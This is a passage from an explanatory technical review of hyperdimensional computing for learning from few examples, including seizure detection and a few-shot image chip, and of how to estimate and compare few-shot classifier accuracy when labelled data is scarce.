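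Supporters of hyperdimensional computing also say it needs little data. Routh, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Compiler-Driven Approximation Tuning for Hyperdimensional Computing* that such systems can learn from limited data without the repeated, computationally intensive adjustments of deep learning. The basic version does avoid these adjustments, but whether it needs less data depends on how it turns items into hypervectors.

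### Random vectors are nearly always unrelated

A hypervector might have 10,000 components, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A program can compare two hypervectors by multiplying them component by component and adding up the products. For two random hypervectors, this is a sum of 10,000 random signs, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Each hypervector has length 100 (the square root of 10,000), so dividing the sum by 100 × 100 gives the cosine of the angle between them, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

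A cosine above 0.05 would be more than five standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance about once in 3.5 million pairs. A program can therefore draw a random hypervector for every new item and almost never produce two that resemble each other. Kanerva makes the same point with bits: two random strings of 10,000 bits differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50.

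A hypervector can therefore be badly damaged and still be recognized. If a fault reverses the signs of a third of its components, its cosine with the original falls from 1 to 0.33, which is still 33 standard deviations above that of an unrelated item. Even fairly similar items can be told apart after such damage. Kanerva considers two strings that differ in only 2,500 bits. After random changes to a third of the first string's bits, the damaged string is on average 3,333 bits from its original and 4,166 bits from the other string.

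### Combining hypervectors

Three operations combine or change hypervectors without making them longer. Bundling adds them component by component, and the sum resembles every hypervector in it. Binding multiplies them component by component, and the product resembles neither of its factors. With only four components,

(+1, −1, −1, +1) × (+1, +1, −1, −1) = (+1, −1, +1, −1)

Multiplying the product by the first factor again returns the second factor, because every component times itself is 1. Binding can therefore attach a value to a label in a way that a program can later undo. The biologist could record a red beetle with black legs and spots as

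record = COLOUR × red + LEGS × black + PATTERN × spotted

where each word stands for its own random hypervector. To find the beetle's colour, a program multiplies the record by COLOUR. The first term becomes "red", and the other two become products that look like random noise. The result has a cosine of about 0.58 with "red" and about 0 with every other colour. The program then looks up the closest entry in a table of known hypervectors, which Kanerva calls the item memory, and recovers "red" exactly.

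Permutation reorders the components, for example by moving each one place along and the last one to the front. The shifted hypervector looks unrelated to the original, so shifting can mark an item's position. To encode "A, then B", a program shifts A and adds B, which gives a different result from shifting B and adding A. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) describes how this works for a continuous stream of data. The program subtracts the oldest item, shifts the sum, and adds the newest item, without re-encoding the whole sequence.

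### How much one vector can hold

The figure of 0.58 comes from a general rule. When a program adds K random hypervectors, the dot product of the sum with any one member is about 10,000, because the member matches itself and the others contribute only noise. The sum's length is about 100√K. The cosine is therefore

10,000 / (100 × 100√K) = 1/√K

An item that is not in the sum still has a cosine of 0, give or take 0.01. The table shows how a member's cosine changes when a fault reverses the signs of some of the sum's components.

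| Items in the sum | No damage | A tenth reversed | A third reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Each item in a sum of five is still easy to recognise after a third of the components are reversed, but in a sum of a thousand, members are hard to tell from absent items even without damage. If the program counts an item as present when its cosine is more than half the expected value, about 6% of absent items will pass. Adding items and damaging components both make members harder to distinguish from absent items, so a vector that is nearly full can't tolerate much damage.

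Thomas and colleagues put a limit on these errors. Suppose a program has a table of m known items and a sum of K of them, with D components. The probability that any absent item passes the halfway mark is at most

2m × e^(−D/8K)

With 10,000 components and 100 items from a table of 1,000, this is below 1%. For 200 items the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The number of components must grow in proportion to the number of items, but only with the logarithm of the size of the table. The guarantee covers one set of items chosen before the program draws its random hypervectors. A similar calculation that covers every possible set of 100 at once requires about 1.5 million components.

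Recovering a list of items from their sum is even harder if the program has to repeatedly find the closest item and subtract it. Kanerva notes that this works only for small sets. Classification is easier because the program only has to find which class's sum is closer to the new case, without recovering the examples.

### Training by addition

In training, a program encodes each labelled example as a hypervector and adds it to the sum for its class. It can add further examples at any time. To classify a new case, it encodes the case the same way and picks the class whose sum has the highest cosine similarity to the new hypervector. Apart from the encoding, this is a nearest-prototype classifier.

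The 1/√K rule holds for unrelated hypervectors, but examples of one class should resemble each other. Suppose the encoder gives any two photographs of the same species a cosine of c = 0.3, and photographs of two different species a cosine of 0.2. With one example per class, a new photograph scores 0.30 for the right species and 0.20 for a wrong one. With K examples, its cosine with the right sum is

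Kc / √(K + K(K − 1)c)

For five examples this gives 0.45, and the score for the wrong species rises to 0.30. The gap widens from 0.10 to 0.15 because the examples' differences partly cancel.

If c is zero, the formula gives zero for any K. This would happen if the biologist's program drew a random hypervector for each photograph. The program would recognise her hundred training photographs even with a third of each hypervector's components reversed, but it could not classify new ones. The method can learn from five examples only if its encoder makes new cases resemble old ones, so the encoder has to contain the prior.

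A common encoder for measurements starts with a random hypervector for the lowest value and flips the signs of more components at each step up. With eleven levels and 10,000 components, each step flips 500 components that haven't been flipped before. Neighbouring levels then have a cosine of 0.9, and the lowest and highest have a cosine of 0. This encoder is appropriate only when nearby values mean similar things, as they do for a beetle's length but not for its catalogue number.

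### Seizures learned from one recording

The best-known evidence for learning from few examples comes from medical signals. In *One-shot Learning for iEEG Seizure Detection Using End-to-end Binary Operations*, Burrello, Schindler and colleagues (2018) tried to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from electrodes inside the skull. They had 99 recordings from 16 patients in Bern, each with 36 to 100 electrodes. Seizures differ between patients, so a detector has to learn each patient's pattern from the few seizures on record.

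The encoder first reduces each electrode's signal to a string of bits, with 1 where the voltage rises and 0 where it doesn't. Six bits in a row form one of 64 codes. Each code and each electrode has its own random hypervector of 10,000 bits. At every moment, the program binds each electrode to its current code and bundles the results across electrodes, then bundles 256 of these moments to summarise half a second. It trains on 40 seconds of normal activity and 10 to 30 seconds of a seizure. It raises an alarm when enough of the last ten half-seconds look more like the seizure than normal activity. The threshold is eight, nine or ten, depending on the patient.

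The program trained on one seizure for eight patients and on two seizures for two more. It detected all 27 of these ten patients' other seizures without a false alarm, after an average delay of 18 seconds. The remaining six patients needed three to six training seizures. Burrello and colleagues grouped the patients after seeing how many training seizures each one needed, so the first group's perfect scores are partly a result of the grouping. Across all 16 patients, the program detected 64 of 65 new seizures. Its specificity, the share of normal activity it did not mistake for a seizure, was below 95% in three patients, including one at 44%.

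One seizure also provides more data than the term "one-shot" suggests, because the program gets between 20 and 60 half-second summaries from it. These summaries are far from independent, but they show how the signal varies during that seizure.

The choice of codes probably explains much of the result. During a seizure the brain's signals become slow and rhythmic, so a few of the 64 codes dominate, whereas normal activity spreads over nearly all of them. The researchers knew this and designed an encoder that counts codes and ignores their order. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, was also perfect in seven of the first ten patients when they gave it counts of such codes. It did worse than the hypervectors in most of the other patients, often by raising more false alarms. This difference is evidence for the rule of adding up examples, which has no weights to overfit. But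 Burrello and colleagues did not test the same rule on the plain counts, so they can't show that the hypervectors were necessary.

The recordings are also short, whereas an implanted device would have to run for months. Each includes only three minutes before the seizure and three minutes after it, so the first ten patients' 39 recordings contain about 3.9 hours without seizures. A detector that raised false alarms at random, 18 times a day on average, would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

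Hyperdimensional computing also suits muscle signals, because a wearable device that reads them has to learn from a few repetitions of a gesture by one person. Abbas Rahimi and colleagues used it in 2016 to recognise hand gestures from electrodes on the skin.

### A chip that learns from fifty pictures

For photographs, nobody has a code as informative as the rise and fall of a brain signal, so engineers take the features from a pre-trained network. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *FSL-HDnn*, built a chip that does this. Its network, ResNet-18, keeps fixed weights from pre-training on ImageNet and computes 512 features for each picture. The chip multiplies these by a table of random signs to get a hypervector of 4,096 components:

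h = Bx

Here x is the list of features and B is the table. Storing B would take 256 kilobytes, so the chip generates it in small blocks as needed.

On a 10-way 5-shot task, the chip trains at 28 pictures a second and uses 6 millijoules per picture, so training on all fifty takes under two seconds and about a third of a joule. It scored 94.1% on flower photographs, compared with 94.5% for fine-tuning. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, it scored 78.3% on traffic signs and 72.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things.

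The comparison with fine-tuning is uncertain because Xu and colleagues stopped full fine-tuning after five passes over the pictures and partial fine-tuning after fifteen, and longer training might have widened the gap. They also report that earlier chips need 2 to 21 times as much energy, but they estimated those figures by assuming five training passes. Much of the saving comes from training in one pass without gradients, and a nearest-prototype classifier on the same features would save just as much energy that way.

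### Hypervectors and ordinary prototypes

Multiplying by B and adding can be done in either order:

Bx₁ + Bx₂ + … + Bx₅ = B(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅)

The chip takes advantage of this by adding the features of a class's five pictures first and encoding the total once. The class hypervector is therefore five times the ordinary prototype, multiplied by the random table.

Comparing hypervectors also gives nearly the same answer as comparing features. Suppose the chip scales each class's sum back to an average, and let p be the class's ordinary prototype. The difference between the two hypervectors is then B(x − p). Each of its 4,096 components adds up 512 differences between features, with random signs, so its typical size is proportional to the straight-line distance between x and p. The chip adds up the components' absolute values, which estimates this distance with a random error of about 1.2%. Apart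 from rounding, the chip should choose the same class as the classifier of Snell and colleagues unless two prototypes are almost equally far away.

Thomas and colleagues prove a related result for encoders that keep only the sign of each component of Bx. The share of components in which two hypervectors differ is approximately the angle between the original feature lists as a fraction of 180 degrees. If the angle is 60 degrees, the hypervectors differ in about 3,333 of 10,000 components, give or take 47. With enough components, each case stays closest to the same class centre as before encoding.

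Most of the accuracy on the chip must therefore come from ResNet-18 and the pictures it was trained on. Xu and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning and with copying the label of the nearest stored picture. Their method beat the nearest-picture method by 4.9 points on average, but that lead could come solely from averaging the examples in each class. They did not report a comparison with nearest prototypes on the same features, which would show whether the random table adds anything.

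The encoding doesn't save memory here either. At 16 bits per number, a prototype of 512 features takes 1 kilobyte, while a class hypervector with 4 bits per component takes 2 kilobytes. Its one practical use is to convert features from the network's four blocks, which produce lists of different lengths, into hypervectors of one length that the same circuit can compare. The chip can then stop early when two successive blocks give the same class. In one setting, this skipped 20% to 25% of the layers and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

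### Encoders that change the answer

Some encoders do not reproduce ordinary prototypes. Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 10 on some scale, and class B has examples at 4 and 6. Both averages are 5, so prototypes cannot separate the classes. But an encoder might give similar hypervectors only to values less than three units apart. A new case at 9 then resembles only the example at 10, so it is closer to A's sum. Thomas and colleagues point out that engineers can build such encoders from random Fourier features, which apply a cosine function to random combinations of the inputs. These features can approximate many measures of similarity. Somebody still has to choose the measure, and the choice of three units matters a great deal when there are only two examples per class.

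The type of component also limits the choice. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (Angioli, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 analysis by Tao Yu and colleagues, which showed that binary hypervectors cannot express some measures of similarity that hypervectors with more possible values per component can. Angioli and colleagues tested components that work like the hours on a clock. Binding adds two positions and wraps around, so with 16 positions, 3 and 15 combine to give 2. On 123 classification datasets, these hypervectors were consistently more accurate than binary ones and could match their accuracy with as little as a quarter of the memory.

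After a first pass that added up the examples, however, their program went through the data again and moved class sums towards examples of the right class and away from examples of the nearest wrong one. Thomas and colleagues describe such extra rounds as common. Routh and colleagues also write that the method typically needs an extensive hyperparameter search to reach the desired accuracy, to make up for its simple way of learning. This search also requires labelled data.

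The encoder can also be trained. *THDC* (Dejonghe and Leroux, 2026) replaced the random hypervectors for pixel positions and colours with ones adjusted by gradient descent. The system still classifies an input by comparing its hypervector with one for each class. On handwritten digits, it reached 94.5% accuracy with 64-component hypervectors, whereas ordinary hyperdimensional computing uses thousands of components.

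On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the trained encoder reached 48.5%. Dejonghe and Leroux report this as a 20% improvement on random hypervectors, but they accept that it is not competitive with deep networks. One of the earlier chips in Xu and colleagues' comparison trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and scored 94.3%. Xu and colleagues' own chip scored 72.5% on CIFAR-100 after learning from five pictures of each of five classes. The scores are not directly comparable, because choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten. The chip could learn its classes from 25 pictures because its network had already learned from ImageNet, while the encoder had a standard training set of 50,000 pictures.

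A trained encoder is a good answer to the objection that random hypervectors aren't suited to any particular task. It does little to support the claim that hyperdimensional computing can learn from small datasets, because training the encoder takes many examples. Someone could train the encoder on earlier tasks and reuse it for new ones, but that is pre-training.

### Broken components and unfamiliar inputs

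Engineers often describe hyperdimensional computing as robust, and it does tolerate faulty hardware well. Some new kinds of memory use electrical currents to calculate inside the memory itself, which saves energy but introduces small errors. Routh and colleagues explain that these errors do little harm because the answer depends on thousands of vector components together. Their software makes calculations less exact to save time. In one example, it computes distances from 1,024 of 2,048 components, which increases the random error in a cosine from about 0.02 to about 0.03. Across their tests, such shortcuts made programs up to 17 times faster on ordinary processors while keeping accuracy within limits set by the user.

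This protection covers only errors that occur after the hypervector is created. On a chip like that of Xu and colleagues, a faulty calculation inside ResNet-18 changes the features before the chip encodes them, and the random table then accurately encodes the wrong features. A fault in the network's learned associations reaches the hypervector in the same way. If the yellow circles that Salman and colleagues drew on their test pictures shift the features towards the wrong class, the hypervectors shift towards it too.

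In the earlier example, a photograph scored 0.45 for the right species and 0.30 for a wrong one. Reversing a tenth of its components at random multiplies both scores by 0.8, giving 0.36 and 0.24, so the right species still scores higher. But a new camera or a change of light can raise one score and lower the other, and adding more components won't correct that.

Thomas and colleagues similarly distinguish random from deliberately chosen noise in their bounds. With 10,000 components, a table of 1,000 items and a 1% chance of failure, their formulas allow about 20 times as much random noise as noise aimed in the worst direction. Although a shift in the inputs is not deliberate, it can resemble worst-case noise more than random noise, because it changes many features together.

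Burrello and colleagues mention patients whose seizures begin sometimes in the left temporal lobe and sometimes in the right, with different patterns at the electrodes. The program has to learn both kinds. If it has been trained only on seizures from the left, the 10,000 bits protect its memory of those but contain no information about seizures from the right.

A classifier of this kind also assigns every input to one of its classes. Suppose the biologist's camera photographs a beetle that belongs to none of her twenty species, and its hypervector is unrelated to all twenty sums. The cosines will scatter around zero, and the program will report the species with the highest one, about 0.02. She could have the program report no match when every cosine falls below a threshold, but she would need labelled photographs to choose that threshold.

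## Estimating accuracy when few labelled examples exist

A system that learns from five examples per class is easy to test if many other labelled examples exist. Researchers who use miniImageNet have 600 labelled pictures of each class, so they can train on five and test on hundreds more. An engineer who labels only a few pictures to save time can label more when she wants to run a test. A biologist who has only five photographs of a beetle would have to catch more beetles to get others. Testing is hard in principle only in the biologist's case, because the shortage of training examples is also a shortage of test examples.

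### What a perfect score proves

Checking that a fixed rule errs on at most 10% of new cases took about thirty examples, and the same reasoning gives a limit for any number of tests. After a perfect score on n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which the probability of such a score falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The table also gives the limit when the classifier makes one mistake.

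| Independent tests | Limit after no errors | Limit after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

These limits are the same for every classifier, whatever its prior. If the user cares about accuracy on each class, they apply to each class separately. If the biologist tested her software on 300 new beetles, fifteen of each species, a perfect score would put an upper limit of 1% on the overall error rate, but an upper limit of 18% on the error rate for any one species.

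The test examples must also not have been used to train the classifier or choose its settings, which excludes the hundred photographs in the support set.

Even a rough estimate of accuracy requires a fair number of tests. If the true accuracy is 80%, it takes about 250 tests to estimate it to within five percentage points either way.

### A benchmark average and a single task

Few-shot papers usually report an average over hundreds of random tasks. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, give a typical example. On photographs of aircraft, logistic regression on CLIP's features averaged 75.8% over 600 tasks with five classes and five examples of each. The 95% confidence interval was ±0.85 points, which looks precise. But it describes the average, and the usual formula is

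interval = 1.96 × (standard deviation across tasks) / √(number of tasks)

A 95% interval of ±0.85 points over 600 tasks implies a standard deviation across tasks of 0.85 × √600 / 1.96, or about 10.6 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one task in three scored below 65% or above 86%. Part of this spread is noise from scoring each task on only 75 queries, but that noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 5 points, so true accuracy must also vary between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

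Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the average over tasks is the right number to report when an application can tolerate bad results on some of them. In a recommendation system, for example, each user is a separate task, and the system can succeed overall even if it serves a few users badly. In medicine, by contrast, a task might be detecting one disease, and a bad result on that task means the system systematically misdiagnoses that disease.

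The interval can mislead even about the average. DTD, a collection of textures, has 840 test images, and each of Lafargue and colleagues' tasks uses 100 of them, so the 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average. An interval computed this way, which Lafargue and colleagues call a closed interval, shows how much the average would vary with new tasks drawn from the same 840 images. An open interval shows how much it would vary with new images from the same source, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

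Open intervals were computed from tasks that shared no images. DTD yields at most eight such tasks, and the interval for logistic regression on CLIP's features grew from ±0.52 to ±4.50 points. Quickdraw has 7.7 million test drawings, enough for far more than 600 tasks without reusing any, so its open interval was narrower, at ±0.36 instead of ±0.66 points.

Wide intervals make it harder to tell which of two methods is better. A paired test helps by running both methods on the same tasks and averaging the difference in their scores. A task that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, and Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between the scores of one pair of methods. With that correlation, if each method's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 2 × 67.5), or 8.1 points, compared with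 14.1 if the methods run on unrelated tasks. Across 135 comparisons, open intervals gave a clear winner in 57 and paired tests in 94.

In one case, on traffic signs, fine-tuned features from a network called DINO beat prototypes on CLIP's features when tasks reused images, but lost to them in the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues infer that a method can win on a particular dataset and lose on the wider population it came from. However, the fine-tuned DINO network's average also fell from 84.2% to 74.9% when tasks stopped reusing images, and each average is far outside the other's confidence interval. The two ways of drawing tasks may have given some signs more weight than others, which could also have changed the winner.

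### Testing on the support set

The biologist has one task and no query set, so she can't use either kind of interval. Three standard procedures estimate accuracy from the support set alone. A 5-way 5-shot task, with 25 labelled pictures, illustrates how each one works and where it fails.

Hold-out testing trains a classifier on some of the labelled pictures and tests it on the rest. With 25 pictures in five classes, for instance, one picture per class can be set aside for testing and the other 20 used for training. With only five test pictures, the score can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, the score has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

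Cross-validation uses every picture as a test once. In the five-fold version, the program splits the 25 pictures into five groups, trains five classifiers on four groups each, tests each classifier on the remaining group, and averages the results. Each classifier trains on only four pictures per class, so it is usually a little worse than the final one, which trains on five. There are also only 25 tests. Even if they were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

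Leaving out one picture at a time lets each classifier train on 24 of the 25, but it can underestimate accuracy because the class of the left-out picture always has one training example fewer than the others. For example, suppose a program ignores its input and always names the class with the most training examples. With two classes of five pictures each, its true accuracy is 50%, but leave-one-out testing gives it 0% because the left-out picture always belongs to the class with fewer training examples.

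The bootstrap draws 25 pictures from the support set at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pictures come up several times and others never do. The program trains on the drawn pictures, tests on the ones that never came up, and repeats this many times. Each round leaves out about nine pictures on average, so the classifier learns from only about 16 different pictures, roughly three per class, and the accuracy estimate tends to be too low.

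Shimabucoro and colleagues measured how far off these estimates are. They used miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS (a few-shot version of CIFAR-100) and Meta-Album, which combines 30 datasets from ten domains. For each task, they estimated accuracy from the support set and compared it with the accuracy on a query set several times larger. They tested Prototypical Networks, MAML, the two transfer baselines of Chen and colleagues, and R2D2, which fits a form of linear regression to learned features. The table shows results for miniImageNet with five classes and five examples of each. The last four columns give the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between estimated and actual accuracy on a task.

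| Method | Actual accuracy | Hold-out | Five-fold | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 21.7 |
| Baseline++ | 64.1 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | 66.1 | 16.6 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| MAML | 59.8 | 26.1 | 13.6 | 42.4 | 43.5 |
| R2D2 | 63.6 | 16.8 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 23.1 |

Five-fold cross-validation was the best of the four estimators for every method. For Prototypical Networks, its estimates averaged 64.0%, about two points below the actual average, but the estimate for a typical task was off by nine points. Leave-one-out testing gave MAML an average of 17.4%, which is worse than guessing. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspected that leaving out an example caused the error by unbalancing the classes. When they divided a support set of the same size among more classes, so that one missing example mattered more, the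 error of leave-one-out testing grew.

They conclude that, with any method and estimator, the estimate has at least a 50% chance of being off by more than 10 points. This claim rests on the miniImageNet results and may be slightly too strong even there. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 9.0 points means that about 37% of the estimates are off by more than 10, which would still be too many for anyone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use. On CIFAR-FS, five-fold cross-validation was off by only 4.7 points on average for R2D2, although R2D2 had no such advantage on the other two collections.

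The networks were also small by current standards, with four layers in the miniImageNet tests. Better features would help to the extent that they raise accuracy, since scores near 100% vary less. With 25 independent tests, the standard deviation is about 4 points if the true accuracy is 95% and about 9 points if it is 70%. The larger figure still applies to a modern network on any task where it gets only 70% right. Shimabucoro, Chavhan and colleagues (2024) again concluded in the journal version of *Evaluating the Evaluators* that no current combination of methods, benchmarks and validation strategies gives a reliable picture of accuracy on individual tasks.

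The 2023 paper suggests estimators that also use results from earlier tasks. Suppose that a method's accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that cross-validation errors have a standard deviation of 11 points. If cross-validation gives 50% on a new task, the best weighted average of the two figures gives the new result a weight of 8² / (8² + 11²), or about 0.35. The combined estimate is 60%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

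This works only if the new task is similar to the earlier ones. BioCLIP 2's accuracy varied so much between sets of insects that the biologist would start with a very wide range of likely accuracies, which would help little.

### Choosing between methods

Sometimes a user only needs to know which of several methods is best, not how accurate each one is. This should be easier, because an estimator that underestimates every method's accuracy by ten points still ranks the methods correctly.

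The estimates often put the methods in the wrong order too. Shimabucoro and colleagues ranked the methods on each task by estimated and by actual accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest average correlation was about 0.4, for the bootstrap on Meta-Album. Procedures with many repetitions, such as the bootstrap and leave-one-out, generally ranked methods better than five-fold cross-validation did, even though their accuracy estimates were worse.

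A correlation of 0.4 was not enough to make choosing a method for each task worthwhile on every dataset. On miniImageNet, choosing by leave-one-out testing gave an average accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 66.1% for using Prototypical Networks on every task. Choosing by the bootstrap gave 73.4% on CIFAR-FS, where the best single method gave 72.1%, and 58.6% on Meta-Album, where the best single method gave 59.4%. Always choosing the best method for each task would have given 71.4% on miniImageNet, 80.1% on CIFAR-FS and 63.5% on Meta-Album, though part of that lead is luck, because the highest of five scores on a limited query set tends to be too high.

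Choosing a single setting worked somewhat better. When the researchers used five-fold cross-validation to set how strongly logistic regression penalises large weights, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.8 on miniImageNet, but fell by 0.9 on Meta-Album. Leave-one-out testing also worked well for Li and colleagues, who had only one blending weight to choose. The 2024 version of the study concludes that existing methods provide enough information to select a learner for each task, which is a more optimistic conclusion than the first version's. The 2023 figures support it only for CIFAR-FS.

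The same problem arises with language models. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that earlier work chose prompts and hyperparameters using many held-out examples, and so needed far more than a few labels. They tried to choose without those examples, using cross-validation and minimum description length, which favours the option that lets the labels be compressed most. Both methods did only slightly better than choosing at random, and far worse than choosing with held-out examples.

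Selecting the support examples can hide the same advantage. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) criticises earlier results on tabular data because they came from an optimised set of examples reused for every query, and a user could not know in advance which examples would work best. The paper instead draws a new random support set for each query and repeats this 128 times for each set size. Its averages show what to expect from a typical set, though a particular user's set may be much better or worse.

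### Settings that change from task to task

Fine-tuning is especially hard to set up without validation data because it has several hyperparameters. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* and built FEWTRANS, a benchmark that does not assume a validation set.

When few labelled examples exist, measured accuracy can depend heavily on which ones are drawn. In one experiment, DINOv2-small, a network pre-trained on 142 million images, was fine-tuned to classify satellite pictures from the EuroSAT collection. With one example per class, the 95% range for accuracy on a single task ran from under 50% to over 80%. Many earlier papers had tested on one to three tasks and reported no error bars, so a different random draw could have reversed their rankings.

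They then looked for the best settings for each of ten one-shot tasks from EuroSAT. The best number of passes over the data ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, varied 25-fold for the pre-trained network and 20-fold for the new classifier on top of it.

The best setting can vary between tasks without doing harm if the other settings are nearly as good. On photographs of aircraft, nine combinations of learning rates averaged between 60.5% and 61.9%. On EuroSAT they averaged between 42.5% and 71.0%, and on one task accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60%. A wrong setting on EuroSAT can lower accuracy by more than any difference between methods.

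Borrowing settings from another dataset is risky too. For one-shot tasks, the best number of passes was 10 on pictures of human actions and 50 on diseased plants. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because one example per class can't be split, and with five examples it finds the best settings for training on four. When Luo and colleagues tried five-fold cross-validation, the settings it chose did worse than those that worked best on average for the dataset, particularly with few examples per class.

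Their remedy is to avoid choosing. They fine-tune the network once for each combination of settings in a grid, and average the resulting scores for each class:

S(x) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the list of class scores that the network trained with setting i gives to picture x, and N is the number of settings. The predicted class is the one with the highest average score. The table gives one-shot accuracy over 50 tasks with nine combinations of learning rates.

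| Images | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 |

The ensemble came within a point of the best setting on EuroSAT and beat it on aircraft, without any extra labels for the new task. It still needs a sensible grid of settings. Luo and colleagues centred theirs on settings that had worked on a separate dataset, so they relied on prior knowledge, and then tried learning rates five times higher and lower. The method requires one training run for each combination of learning rates.

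One badly trained network can also distort the average. If three settings give two classes the scores (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 1.5), the first class wins with a total of 5 to 3.5. If the third network is badly trained and gives (0, 10) instead, the second class wins by 12 to 5. Bad settings did little damage in Luo and colleagues' tests, but they acknowledge having no proof that the average will always approach the best setting. The ensemble also doesn't estimate its own accuracy, so the biologist could use it to get a better classifier and still not know how good that classifier is.

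### Validation pictures from the web

Another way to choose settings is to validate on extra pictures. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for pictures whose captions matched the class names, and kept about 50 per class. The labels are unreliable because a search for "lemon" also finds a lemon-coloured umbrella. The pictures also differ in style from the training photographs.

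These web pictures don't help in choosing a version of CLIP when they are used as an ordinary validation set. As CLIP is fine-tuned on sixteen labelled photographs per class, its accuracy rises on those photographs but falls on the web pictures, so the version that does best on the web pictures is the one before any fine-tuning. The version that does best on the training photographs is the last one, which has overfitted.

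Wang and colleagues combine the two. For each saved version of the network, G is its accuracy on the training photographs minus the lowest accuracy of any version on them, and P is the same difference for the web pictures. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2GP / (G + P)

Suppose training accuracy is 70% at the start, 85% halfway and 100% at the end, while accuracy on the web pictures falls from 60% to 56% to 50%. G is 0, 15 and 30, and P is 10, 6 and 0. The scores are 0, 8.6 and 0, so the program picks the halfway version.

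On ImageNet, full fine-tuning for 50 passes without validation reached 72.3% on ordinary test pictures and averaged 59.3% on four altered versions of the test. Wang and colleagues used the score to select the network after three passes, which reached 72.6% and 60.9%. Selecting with the ordinary test answers, which no real user has, gave 72.8% and 60.7%, so the web pictures worked almost as well. They also used the score to decide how many layers to train, and training only the last four raised the results to 73.4% and 61.8%.

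When one accuracy only rises and the other only falls, as in this example, the first and last versions score zero, so the program always picks a version in between. This score could not show that the original network was best, even if fine-tuning did only harm, as it can on a lopsided medical sample.

The method depends on the web having pictures of each class under its name. The biologist could find some for the nineteen known species, but not for the new one. Because the web pictures have wrong labels and come from a different distribution, accuracy on them can't be used as an estimate of accuracy on her beetles.

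### Comparing models and methods under the same rules

Using the ensemble instead of a validation set, Luo and colleagues compared pre-trained models on ten collections, including sketches, fungi, diseased plants and satellite images. Tasks had two to fifteen classes in most collections, with unequal numbers of examples per class and never more than ten. They ran 600 tasks per collection. The table gives average accuracy after full fine-tuning.

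| Pre-trained model | Pre-training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 68.9 |
| Five newer networks | 1 million | 77.4 to 78.0 |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 79.5 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | 82.7 |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8 |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3 |

The five newer networks scored nearly the same despite different designs and training methods, while models pre-trained on more images did better. DINOv2 beat CLIP with fewer images, however, so the number of images is not the whole explanation. The best model also depends on the subject. DINOv2-base scored 74.9% on fungi, whose Latin names are rare in web captions, compared with 54.8% for CLIP. CLIP led on aircraft, with 78.8% to DINOv2-base's 70.3%.

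The choice of method mattered much less. On the part of CLIP that processes images, a linear probe scored 77.2%, full fine-tuning scored 81.0%, and seven methods that train only a small number of weights scored between 81.2% and 82.3%. Luo and colleagues write that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms these lighter methods, and attribute this to the very small changes full fine-tuning makes to each layer's weights. However, their tables show the opposite for LoRA, which was ahead by 0.85 points in a paired comparison over 6,000 tasks. They call this difference negligible.

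Full fine-tuning did look better in tests that also used CLIP's class names. Six methods designed for models like CLIP scored between 80.1% and 81.5%. Most of them train a few input vectors in place of a written prompt. Fine-tuning both halves of CLIP scored 82.7%, and fine-tuning only the half that processes text scored 83.8%. On classes absent from the support set, all six methods scored lower (64.4% to 68.7%) than unadapted CLIP (69.3%), while the fine-tuned models scored higher (70.6% to 71.3%). Gains on new classes had been claimed for some of the six methods in earlier benchmarks.

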